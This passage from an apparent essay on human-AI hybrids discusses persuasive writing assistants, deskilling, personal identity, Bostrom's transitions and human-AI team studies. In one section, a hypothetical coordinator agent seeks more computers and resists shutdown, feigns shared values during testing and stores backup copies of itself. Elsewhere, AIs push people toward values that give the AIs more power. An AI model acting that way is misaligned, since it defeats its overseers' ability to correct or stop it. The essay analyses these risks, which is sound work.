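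Writing assistants influence people less openly. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text for or against. They were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the view it had suggested.

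Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues confirmed the effect in two experiments with 2,582 people (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). The topics included the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. The shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to a second-hand summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

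*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Writers who use an opinionated assistant spend less time searching their own memories for ideas and more time judging and extending what the assistant offers. They can reject any single suggestion, but the suggestions still determine what they think about. If the researcher began a report on her failed cells with "The most likely cause is" and an agent completed the sentence, she would start by evaluating the agent's answer instead of looking for her own.

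She might later remember the idea as hers. Gutoreva and colleagues stress the importance of source monitoring, the ability to remember whether one saw something, inferred it or heard it from somebody else. Without this ability, people can't discount what they learned from an unreliable source. A sentence she half wrote herself is harder to trace than a colleague's remark, and an idea that arrived through a direct link to her brain might be harder still.

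### Skills that fade

A person can keep her values and still lose the ability to act on them. The battery researcher caught her planning agent's mistake because she knew what a sound cell looks like. After ten years of reading summaries, she might no longer know, even if she still cared about getting the answer right.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A Polish study published in 2025 covered 19 doctors at four centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some procedures without it. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports 795 unassisted procedures before the AI was introduced and 648 after. The share in which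 doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

Krzysztof Budzyń and Marcin Romańczyk, who co-wrote the study, told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". It could also reflect changes in patients or working conditions over those few months. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that evidence of this kind does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

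A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards.

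The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and then fell back to 36.3 once it was switched off. The difference between the first and last periods disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the individual doctors, so the doctors were about as good without AI as they had been before using it.

The trial makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely among experienced doctors, but it cannot rule out a smaller loss. The worst result within its margin of error is a fall to about 23 per cent. The trial excluded polyps under five millimetres, which are easier to miss, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last period. The two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of AI assistance weakens a trained doctor's own ability to spot polyps. Neither followed anyone for the many years that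 a hybrid would have to last.

Both studies concern AI that marks spots on a screen, while the researcher's agents also explain and recommend. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that relying too much on this kind of help is more serious, because the machine weighs the evidence as well as doing the routine work. They worry about delegation without rules for who justifies and checks a conclusion, though they do not think every lost skill is a disaster. One such rule might be that the researcher writes down her own explanation of a failure before she reads her agents' explanations. This would keep her in practice and could help her notice when the agents had changed her mind.

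### Whether the same person remains

A more radical merger would replace parts of the brain or add so much to it that the original became a small part of the whole. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that the person who chose such a merger might not survive it.

Schneider argues mainly against patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information processing and survives as long as the pattern does. Many people who hope to merge with machines, including Kurzweil, hold some version of it. Schneider imagines an enthusiast who gets an internet connection in the retina, then extra circuits for working memory, and after years of upgrades has a mind far beyond any human one. Each upgrade changes the pattern, so a patternist has to say how much can change before the original person is gone. It is hard to draw that line without being arbitrary.

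Copying causes another difficulty. If a machine scanned the battery researcher's brain and ran a perfect simulation while she sat beside it, both would have her pattern. They could not both be her, because one might go home while the other stayed in the laboratory. So having the same pattern cannot be enough to make someone the same person. Merging seems little safer under other theories. If a person is essentially her living brain, replacing the brain kills her. Schneider does not claim to know which theory is right. She thinks people should be very cautious about an operation that might end their lives and leave somebody else with their memories.

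David Chalmers, who wrote about Otto's notebook with Andy Clark, had already given a more hopeful argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He imagines surgeons replacing one per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job, until none of the original is left after a hundred months. It would be strange to say that the man was alive after 36 months and dead after 37, when the change was tiny and his thoughts continued as before. If he survives every replacement, he is still alive after the last one.

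Chalmers also thinks the man would stay conscious. Otherwise his experience would have to fade, or vanish at a single step, while he went on sincerely reporting that nothing had changed.

One could object that, by the same reasoning, a heap of sand would never stop being a heap if someone removed one grain at a time. Defenders of Chalmers can answer that survival is different because a person either lives or does not, but philosophers dispute that too. His argument still makes gradual replacement look safer than sudden replacement.

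Chalmers's thought experiment gives much less support to enhancement, because its circuits do exactly what the old neurons did, while enhancement is meant to make the brain do something new. Many small changes could also add up. Values do not come in percentages, but if each of a hundred upgrades left 99 per cent of a person's values intact, only about 37 per cent would remain. Someone might lose most of their values this way and still be the same person, just as a person can join a violent movement they once found repellent.

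If Schneider's fear is justified, a committee could choose a woman for her character and end up giving power to a different person with her name and memories. This would be a disaster for the woman, and nobody could fairly ask her to volunteer without warning her about it. The successor's behavior matters most to everyone else, and a new person with the same decent values would be no more dangerous than the old one.

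If Chalmers is right, the volunteer has less to fear, but other people still need to know what she will want after the last upgrade. It would be reasonable to keep calling her the human core only if her values, not just her memories and legal identity, still directed the hybrid. Her sponsors could partly check this. Before the first operation, she could record her decisions in a few hundred difficult cases, and people who knew her could compare them with her later ones. Some differences might be improvements. But if she no longer minded causing unnecessary suffering, knowing that she was still the same person would not help anyone.

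## How the human part could become unnecessary

If the battery researcher's agents can one day do everything just as well without her, she will have little to bargain with when she disagrees with them. Turchin and colleagues took their warning about a second transition from Bostrom, but his argument is somewhat different, and the difference affects how well the warning applies to a person with an implant.

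### Bostrom's two transitions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) discusses two transitions. The first is the arrival of machine intelligence, and his main example is whole brain emulation. The second comes when emulated researchers build an AI that can improve itself.

In the first passage, several rival powers come through the first transition and none can dominate the others. A later breakthrough could put one of them far enough ahead to form a singleton. That breakthrough might be self-improving AI or a new military technology. Bostrom imagines two projects that reach superintelligence a few days apart. If research then runs thousands or millions of times faster than human research, the leader could finish the next technology before its rival caught up. The lead would be worth much less if spies could spread the new technology as quickly as the leader developed it.

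He also suspects that the leader would be more willing to use its advantage than a power at the same point in the first transition, because it would have superintelligent advice about its options. If its decision-makers were digital, the threat of retaliation would hardly deter it, since backups would restore them even if an enemy destroyed nine-tenths of them. The losers in this passage are the other powers, and the winner could still be a group of emulated people in full control of their new AI.

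The second passage is closer to what Turchin and colleagues have in mind. Bostrom asks whether researchers should try to develop emulation before AI, in the hope that emulations would be safer. He objects that AI would still be possible afterwards. Mature AI would be the more powerful technology and would make emulation obsolete, except as a way of preserving particular people's minds, whereas emulation would not make AI obsolete. A world that develops AI first may therefore face one dangerous transition, but a world that develops emulation first faces two. If p1 is the risk of catastrophe in the first transition and p2 is the risk in the second for a world that survived the first, then:

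total risk = p1 + (1 − p1) × p2

Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk. Emulation carries a 15 per cent risk, and emulated researchers then reduce the risk from AI to 20 per cent. The total risk of starting with emulation is 32 per cent, slightly worse than going straight to AI, even though each of the two transitions is less risky on its own. Starting with emulation would be safer only if the emulations reduced the risk from AI below about 18 per cent.

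Brain emulations running on fast computers would be closer to AI in speed than living people are. Bostrom imagines a careful team of emulations that runs 100,000 times faster than a human brain and is six months ahead of its competitors. That lead would give the team the equivalent of 50,000 years to work out how to control AI. He concludes that AI would probably be less dangerous in a world that already had emulations, but that it is very unclear whether this would make up for the risk of an additional transition. In his view, the emulation route should attract only people who are quite pessimistic about the ability of biological humans to manage AI.

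### From emulations to implants

Neither passage mentions implants. Turchin and colleagues extended the point to any superintelligence with humans inside it, and wrote that such a system "always" has this problem. They also described the new AI as appearing inside the system that people belong to, whereas in Bostrom's version emulations invent it as a separate technology.

The extension is reasonable, because a living brain could become obsolete for the same reasons as an emulated one. A hybrid is even more vulnerable in two ways. It already contains AI, so a second transition might need only an upgrade. If a company replaces the model behind the battery researcher's four agents over a weekend, they could be far more capable by Monday, while she would be unchanged. She also cannot run her brain 100,000 times faster, as an emulation might, so a six-month lead would give her only six months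 to think. Her agents could do a great deal of safety research in that time, but she could check very little of it.

The word "always" is too strong, though, because Bostrom says only that AI would remain possible after emulation, not that somebody will build it. The people in a hybrid might refuse an upgrade, or use services too limited to take over, but they would have to keep refusing while others offered them something better.

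A *LessWrong* commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* was surprised that Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence. The commenter expected a hybrid to combine the best aspects of the biological and machine intelligence available at the time. This is plausible while the brain still has something to add. But machines improve every year and brains hardly change, so a hybrid's advantage over machines could disappear from one decade to the next.

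### Unnecessary, powerless or removed

The claim that an AI no longer needs its humans could mean several things. A person is unnecessary if the system would work as well without her, powerless if she cannot change what it does, and removed if she is no longer part of it.

These conditions often occur separately. A shareholder who knows nothing about engines is unnecessary to the daily work of a car company, but she and the other shareholders can dismiss its directors. Licklider's operators, who did only what engineers had failed to automate, were necessary and had little say. Turchin and colleagues describe still worse possibilities, in which an unfriendly AI keeps people as slaves because they are cheap workers in some fields, or uses living brains as efficient computers. Someone can also lose her place while she is still useful. The battery researcher's employer might disconnect her because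 a manager wrongly believes the agents can do the work alone.

A person whose work is no longer needed can also remain essential because the work is done for her. A hybrid that exists to carry out the researcher's wishes cannot do its job if it replaces her with a better source of wishes. Bostrom allows for something similar when he says emulation would still be useful for preserving particular minds.

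Becoming unnecessary therefore takes away a protection, though it is not a disaster in itself. While the agents need the researcher to finish a project, she can stop it by refusing to work. Once they can finish alone, her refusal no longer stops them, and her authority has to come from something else, such as the law, a password or the agents' own goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AI can also have power without formal authority. It might do so many of a company's small daily tasks that the managers who give it orders can no longer do without it.

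### A component that outgrows the person

In the most dramatic case, one of the agents takes control. Suppose the coordinator's goal is to complete as many projects as possible, and an upgrade makes it a better planner than the researcher. As Sotala and Yampolskiy explain, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Bostrom have argued that more resources and continued existence help with almost any goal. The coordinator would complete more projects if it had more computers, could not be switched off, and did not have to wait for approvals, so it could seek all three without any hostility towards the researcher.

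If the AI tried to get them at once, she would notice and shut it down. A capable planner would foresee this and behave well until she could no longer stop it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AI with the wrong goals might pretend to share human values while people were testing it, and might hide its goals much better than a person could. Meanwhile, it could obtain its own accounts for legitimate reasons and store backup copies of itself elsewhere. By the time she became suspicious, switching off the copy in her laboratory might achieve little.

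The coordinator could outgrow the researcher without being a genius. An AI that only thought twice as fast as a person could, other things being equal, beat that person at any intellectual task with a time limit, and Sotala and Yampolskiy count social skills among such tasks. Many copies of the AI might also coordinate better than a group of people. Sotala and Yampolskiy also report the view of the physicist David Deutsch, who denies that superintelligence is possible. He argues that human minds are already universal reasoners and that computers can at best speed up the testing of theories. Even if he is right that machines can't have thoughts beyond human reach, a coordinator that took an afternoon to reach conclusions that took the researcher a year would still have outgrown her.

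Her experience might not warn her either. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a scenario in which AI improves gradually for ten years, everyone begins to feel safe, and then a hardware breakthrough makes it improve very quickly. Ten years of good cooperation would be real evidence about the coordinator she had worked with, but much weaker evidence about a far more capable successor.

This danger arises only if the hybrid contains an agent with goals of its own, but users have strong commercial reasons to prefer agents to tools. Engineers could prevent a takeover by making sure the coordinator shared the researcher's goals. But that would require them to solve the alignment problem, which the hybrid was supposed to make unnecessary.

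### Giving the work away

Control can also pass to machines that are perfectly loyal. In "Unconscious outsourcers?", Bostrom imagines that scientists learn to separate an emulated mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard are easier to connect, which encourages further standardisation. An emulation can then send its arithmetic to a firm called Gauss-Modules and hire another, Coleridge Conversations, to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it can let certified "executive modules" read its goals and run its life, because they will achieve those goals better than the emulation would.

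Some emulations would prefer to do things for themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables. They would be less efficient, and would eventually lose out if resources kept flowing to more efficient competitors. The result might be an immensely productive economy in which nobody was conscious, which Bostrom compares to "a Disneyland without children".

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Nick Bostrom speculated in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that people might hand so many skills to unconscious external modules that they would stop experiencing anything. An implant user is in less danger of this because she keeps a living brain whatever she delegates, but she could still lose any role in deciding what happens.

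The battery researcher made four decisions in the water experiment, and she could give them up one at a time. Suppose that after a year she has approved 98 of the last 100 plans without changes, so she lets the cheaper ones go ahead automatically. A year later, a reviewing agent is catching more faulty results than she does, so she stops checking results herself. Then she lets the agents follow up each result with whatever experiment ranks highest. Finally, she lets them propose the questions, because theirs have led to better batteries than hers. She now receives a monthly summary. She gave up each decision herself, and each step was a reasonable response to the evidence.

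Even if the agents really do pursue her goals, she can lose something when they make the choices for her. People don't have all their goals worked out in advance. She might discover that she cares about a cheap battery for poor countries only when she has to choose between it and a more powerful one. She also sometimes knows things that her agents don't, such as the technician's remark that the moisture sensor reads low. If she only gets a summary after the choice is made, she has no chance to mention the remark beforehand.

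The researcher could in principle take back the decisions, but her skills may have faded by then. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect AIs to become harder to replace as they make more of a society's decisions. Her laboratory might by then run on a schedule that no human staff could maintain.

Bostrom noted that outsourcing would hardly work if a mathematics module had to fit a particular language module, and both had to fit the part that makes decisions. The most efficient arrangement would then look roughly like a whole human mind. He saw no good reason to be confident that modules would depend on each other in this way. Today's AI companies do sell single models with many skills, so the market looks less modular than he imagined. But this doesn't help the researcher, because a model that combines language, mathematics and planning doesn't need a person to supply any of them.

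### The bottleneck in numbers

How quickly people give up decisions probably depends on how much they lose by keeping them. We can calculate that loss using Gwern Branwen's argument from Amdahl's law that a slow human limits the speed of the whole system.

Suppose a job needs 1,000 hours of human work. In the hybrid, the person does 50 hours of it, or five per cent, and AI does the other 950 hours' work 1,000 times faster than people would, in 57 minutes. The job takes 50 hours and 57 minutes, so it runs only about 20 times faster than before. The table shows what happens if AI takes over more of the person's share and does it equally well.

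| Hours left to the person | Total hours for the job | Times faster than before |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.95 | 19.6 |
| 25 | 25.98 | 38.5 |
| 10 | 10.99 | 91 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 500 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 |

Removing the first 25 hours of human involvement makes the hybrid about twice as fast, and removing the other 25 makes it a further 26 times as fast. A company that slowly reduces human involvement would therefore see modest improvements in speed for a long while, then an enormous one as it removed the last few hours.

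Sotala and Yampolskiy make this point about the development of AI itself. They write that halving the human contribution can at most double the speed, which may make the process seem relatively safe, but that going from 50 per cent human involvement to one per cent could make development "ninety-nine times faster". By Amdahl's law the maximum is 50 times faster, because the minimum time falls from half the original to a hundredth, but this correction does little to weaken their warning.

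The calculation assumes that only the person delays the machines, but in the battery laboratory the robots also need a month, or about 720 hours, to charge and discharge the cells. If the agents need one hour of computing and the researcher spends four hours on her decisions, the experiment takes 725 hours. Removing her would save about half of one per cent of that time, which is hardly worth the risk of missing another faulty sensor.

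The pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest in work that happens almost entirely inside computers, such as software, finance and mathematics. Much of AI research is also like this, though large training runs take time too. This is unfortunate, because a second transition would probably begin in AI research.

### A person who only sets goals

A defender of hybrids can object that a person's share of the work need not stay the same as the machines get faster. Licklider wanted people to set the goals, and goals don't have to change whenever computers get faster. If the researcher spends one hour a month giving her agents new goals, they lose at most one hour in 720, or about 0.14 per cent of their time, even if they stand idle while she thinks. That is true whether they are ten times faster than people or 1,000 times. As they do more, her share of the total work shrinks towards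 zero without anyone taking a decision away from her.

This reply is strong when the goals are clear and rarely need revision, but it weakens the more often the work raises questions that only she can answer. Suppose one comes up for every 1,000 hours' worth of human work, and each takes her an hour. Agents that are 1,000 times faster than people will reach a question after an hour and then wait an hour for her answer, so they are idle half the time. At 10,000 times human speed, they reach one every six minutes of work and are idle about 91 per cent of the time. However fast they become, they can't complete more than 1,000 hours' worth of work for each hour she spends on their questions. She could have them combine small questions into a few large ones, but large questions take longer to understand.

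A monthly meeting is also little use against a rival who can act sooner. If somebody attacks her laboratory's computers between meetings, the agents will have to respond without her. She can approve some responses in advance, as governments do for nuclear war, but only to attacks that she or her advisers have thought of.

Instructions that seem clear can also turn out to be ambiguous. The researcher's order in the water experiment left the planning agent to judge which failures counted, and she caught its mistake only because she checked. Agents working at 1,000 times human speed would do more than 80 years' worth of work between two monthly meetings, and a small misunderstanding at the beginning could affect all of it.

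The objection shows that keeping the person can require few resources, which removes one motive for getting rid of her. But she may still have no influence, just as a monarch who reads out a speech written by ministers takes up little of a government's time but does not decide what is in the speech.

### Rivals without people

Even if the researcher's hybrid works perfectly and stays loyal to her, a separate AI with no human part could defeat it. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the concern that gradual progress would allow many AIs to compete, and that those least burdened with goals such as respecting human values would win. They also report the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that, because human minds evolved for a world very unlike a digital one, even uploads would have to become quite different from humans to keep up with AIs. This argument applies even more strongly to implants, which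 leave much more of the original brain in place.

Bostrom describes a similar disadvantage among companies that employ emulations. A company whose emulated workers insist on staying alive has to pay for their upkeep forever, even when it no longer needs them. A competitor whose workers are willing to be deleted can adapt to every change in demand. A hybrid has the first company's disadvantage by design, because it must keep its core person whether or not she contributes anything.

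The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to doubt that people would lose everything. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at every task, so AIs might still find it worthwhile to trade with people. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that people could still earn too little to live on, and cite the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had replaced many of them. Every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. An AI might also prefer to get rid of its human trading partners and build better ones.

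The risk to a hybrid depends on the size of its disadvantage and the kind of competition it faces. Companies with slightly higher costs than their rivals often survive for decades, so a hybrid that lost a seventh of one per cent of its working time would be at little risk in an ordinary market. But if the first project to reach the next breakthrough could prevent all the others from continuing, as in Bostrom's story of two projects a few days apart, even a small delay might be fatal. The first hybrid in the table, with its 20-fold speedup, might also lose such a race against a rival with a 1,000-fold speedup.

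The researcher cannot solve this problem by choosing better agents or keeping more decisions for herself. Each decision she keeps may reduce the risk from within her hybrid but also make it slower than its rivals. She would need some protection that applied to her rivals too.

### The dispute over the global brain

As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise his view, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks superintelligence will come from connecting and improving the "global brain", the collective intelligence of everyone on Earth. He does not expect a single machine to leave humanity behind, because the distributed intelligence of many minds in a society always outmatches that of an individual, which makes a computer on its own exceedingly unlikely to become superintelligent. He accepts that improving the global brain will bring its own difficulties, but not the ones people usually have in mind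 when they worry about AI.

If he is right, a network of linked people looks more promising than a single enhanced person, and a rogue AI would be like one brilliant scientist trying to outdo all the world's universities.

Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that an AI need not be confined to one machine, and could spread over many places and take control of much of the Internet. AIs that can copy themselves and communicate perfectly might be better understood as parts of one mind than as separate individuals, and enough of them could form a society of their own. They might then make up most of the global brain and do things that the rest of it, including the people, disagreed with.

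This reply accepts that groups are more intelligent than individuals, and denies only that the groups have to consist mainly of people. The engineer J. Storrs Hall argued that an AI would gain more by specialising and trading than by working on its own improvement in isolation. His argument supports the reply, because a community of AIs could trade with one another, improve together and leave people behind.

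Heylighen's defenders could answer that a thousand copies of one AI are not much like a thousand different people. If the battery researcher and her five colleagues added a thousand copies of the same simulation agent to their network, six of its 1,006 members would be human. Yet the copies might all overlook the same flaw in an experiment, and one sceptical chemist could contribute more than the last 900 copies. Perfect communication could make this worse by spreading each mistake to every copy.

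That is a good reason to want variety in the network, but variety can also come from machines, since different companies can train different models on different data. Heylighen's view gives a reason to keep the human core only if people contribute a kind of variety that machines cannot, and continue to do so as the machines improve.

### Authority without superior ability

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the philosopher Blay Whitby expects computers to augment humans, not replace them. He points out that there has been no consistent historical trend of the most intelligent people acquiring the most authority. He also doubts that AIs would have any particular motive to act against people.

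Generals and presidents routinely give orders to people cleverer than they are, which is some evidence that the battery researcher could stay in charge of agents that surpass her. But those subordinates are only slightly more capable than their leaders, and they need salaries, fear prison and cannot copy themselves. History gives us little evidence about how human authority would fare without these conditions.

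Whitby expects computers to augment people, and much of what they have done so far fits that expectation. The history of British horses is a reason not to rely on it. The number of horses peaked about 70 years after the first railways between cities opened, and somebody who saw steam engines and horses working side by side in those decades might have concluded that engines would never replace horses. A rogue coordinator might take resources from people even if it wanted them for a harmless purpose. The researcher could also lose her role without the AI having any such motive, if she handed over her decisions or an owner removed her to save money.

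The economist Robin Hanson accepts that people may become unnecessary and argues that they could still live well. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, he compares the conflict between humans and AIs to the conflict between generations with different values. What AIs want would matter less if they traded voluntarily with humans and obeyed the law enough to respect human property. The economist James Miller points out that younger people could band together to take the wealth of retirees, who no longer produce anything, but don't. AIs might similarly let humanity retire on a small fraction of the world's wealth.

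Hanson's proposal has the advantage that it doesn't require people to remain useful. Unlike a horse, the researcher could own shares in her agents' work and live on the income after her own work was no longer needed. But she would no longer direct the hybrid. If the purpose of a hybrid is to put human values in charge of a superintelligence, this one would have failed, even if she lived comfortably and in peace.

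The comparison with retirement is also weaker than it looks. Young workers expect to grow old, many retired people are their parents, and pensioners can vote. AIs would not age or have parents to support. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that AIs might see no reason to keep people around once people had almost no power. They also describe ways AIs could harm people while respecting their property, such as selling them addictive products or encouraging them to adopt values that shift more power to the AIs.

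Moravec wanted governments to tax the AIs' output to support people, and to require AIs by law to be safe and obedient. Anders Sandberg thought it would be a mistake to rely on legal and economic controls alone, though they would make a broader strategy more robust. Sotala and Yampolskiy see enforcement as the main difficulty. Once AIs became very powerful, neither people nor simpler programs could make them obey the law, so the enforcers would have to be AIs too. Somebody would first have to build enforcers that reliably respected human values.

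## What human-machine teams show about the human contribution

The battery researcher's check on her planning agent helped because the agent had wrongly rejected a good cell. If the agent had been right, the check would have taken time and given her a chance to make a mistake. Whether she improves the agent's results depends on how good the agent already is and how well she can tell when it is wrong. Chess players have been learning this since 1998, and doctors and AI researchers more recently.

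### Chess after Deep Blue

A year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first match of what he called Advanced Chess. Each player had a computer beside the board. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers, but with them they drew 3–3. In a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. No computer played alone, so the match could not show whether either man made his machine stronger.

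The more famous result came from a 2005 online "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. The entrants included grandmasters with computers and Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with a few ordinary computers. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the programs to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that weak players with computers and a good method could beat a strong computer, and even strong players who had computers but a worse method. People still cite his conclusion in support of human-AI teams, though it rests on a single tournament.

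For some years, human-machine chess teams kept an edge over engines playing alone. Kevin Kelly reported in Wired in 2014 that teams had won 53 games at that year's Freestyle Battle, while engines alone had won 42. Such totals depend partly on how many of each kind entered and what hardware they had. At a similar tournament in 2017, the engine Zor reportedly finished first and the best human-machine team came third.

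Hardly anyone could now correct a chess engine during a normal game. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, while the strongest engines are rated around 3600 on engine lists. The two scales are not directly comparable, but if the gap were 700 points, the usual formula would give the weaker player an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)), or less than two points from a hundred games.

A person has a better chance of contributing in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. The player picks the opening, decides which lines to analyze for another night, and compares the results when engines recommend different moves. Yet the great majority of games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. If some players added much more than others, we would expect them to win more often. But chess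 may be a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case a player could make a real contribution without ever changing a result. The finals also have no unaided engines on the same hardware for comparison, so they can't show how much the players contribute.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) studied the human contribution by pairing two chess programs: Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, and Maia, a much weaker program that imitates human moves. Maia sometimes had the better move, so in principle the pair could play a good deal better than Leela alone, but it was hard to tell when to use Maia's move. A chooser that relied on chess expertise recognised only a small share of those moments, and a network that learned by trial and error did better. Maia is only a stand-in for a person, but the result suggests that people may still contribute good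 ideas when they are no longer the best judges of which ones to use.

### When a person overrules the machine

The same difficulty arises whenever a person can overrule a machine. Take a task with two possible answers, and suppose the machine alone is right in a share a of cases. The person corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share f of its right answers. Then:

team accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − af

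She improves the results only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). If the machine is right 73 per cent of the time, she has to be about 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 95 per cent she has to be 19 times as likely, and at 99 per cent, 99 times. If she caught three of the 95 per cent machine's five errors in a hundred cases but wrongly overruled four of its right answers, the number of right answers would fall from 95 to 94, even though she would be better than most people at spotting its mistakes. If her own skills fade while she works with it, she stops helping even sooner.

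The largest collection of older evidence fits this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by ten points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower.

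The teams did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. Against whichever partner was better by itself, they did worse.

| Comparisons | Team against the better partner (g) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended work | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
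| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions is probably real. The results differ much more clearly depending on whether people or AI did better alone. In one set of experiments described by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. On a task with pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

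In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and the human made the final decision. The loss of 0.54 therefore comes largely from letting the weaker partner decide, as a hybrid must do once its machines have overtaken its human core. That loss may be worth accepting. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing a team with people alone makes sense where the law or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI's values do not match human ones. An experiment that counts correct answers about hotel reviews does not measure the value of a person being able to stop a machine that has the wrong goal.

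### Doctors and a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 50 doctors each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in marked both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

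The doctors' median diagnostic score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance, even though the model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

Part of the gap may come from how people used the model. The researchers had written a careful prompt for the model's own attempt, while the doctors received no training and had to work out what to ask. Somebody had also already examined the patients and written up the findings, so the trial did not measure whether a doctor would notice that a man winces when he turns, or get him to admit how much he drinks.

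A 2025 trial by some of the same researchers, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, had a better result for doctors. It tested 92 of them on decisions about treating and managing patients, where there is often no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, but took longer on each case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone. So doctors can benefit from a model and still add nothing measurable to its answers, at least when the case is already written up.

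None of the doctors, chess players or AI researchers in the teams described here worked through an implant, so there is no direct evidence on how one would change a person's contribution.

### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI, and teams seemed most likely to outperform both the human and the AI working alone when they did creative work with generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* limited to generative AI. It covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis.

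The results are similar to the earlier ones. Teams beat people alone by a g of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments. This loss looks larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks were different, so it doesn't show that people have become more of a hindrance. The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains.

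Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This evidence is preliminary, because only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest following it up, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The result does fit the arithmetic of overruling, because a researcher who measures the water while an agent runs the simulations has fewer chances to overrule the agent when it is right.

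Vaccaro and colleagues divided their own work this way. They set the rules for which studies to include, and AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers. Humans checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. The disagreements on full papers came from papers that the second AI could not open. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that different models may still make the same errors, and want larger independent audits.

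The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments must have used models well behind the best ones of late 2026. It also could include only tasks that people could do alone. This excludes projects that neither a person nor an AI could finish without the other, which would be the best possible case for a hybrid.

### Judgement in AI research

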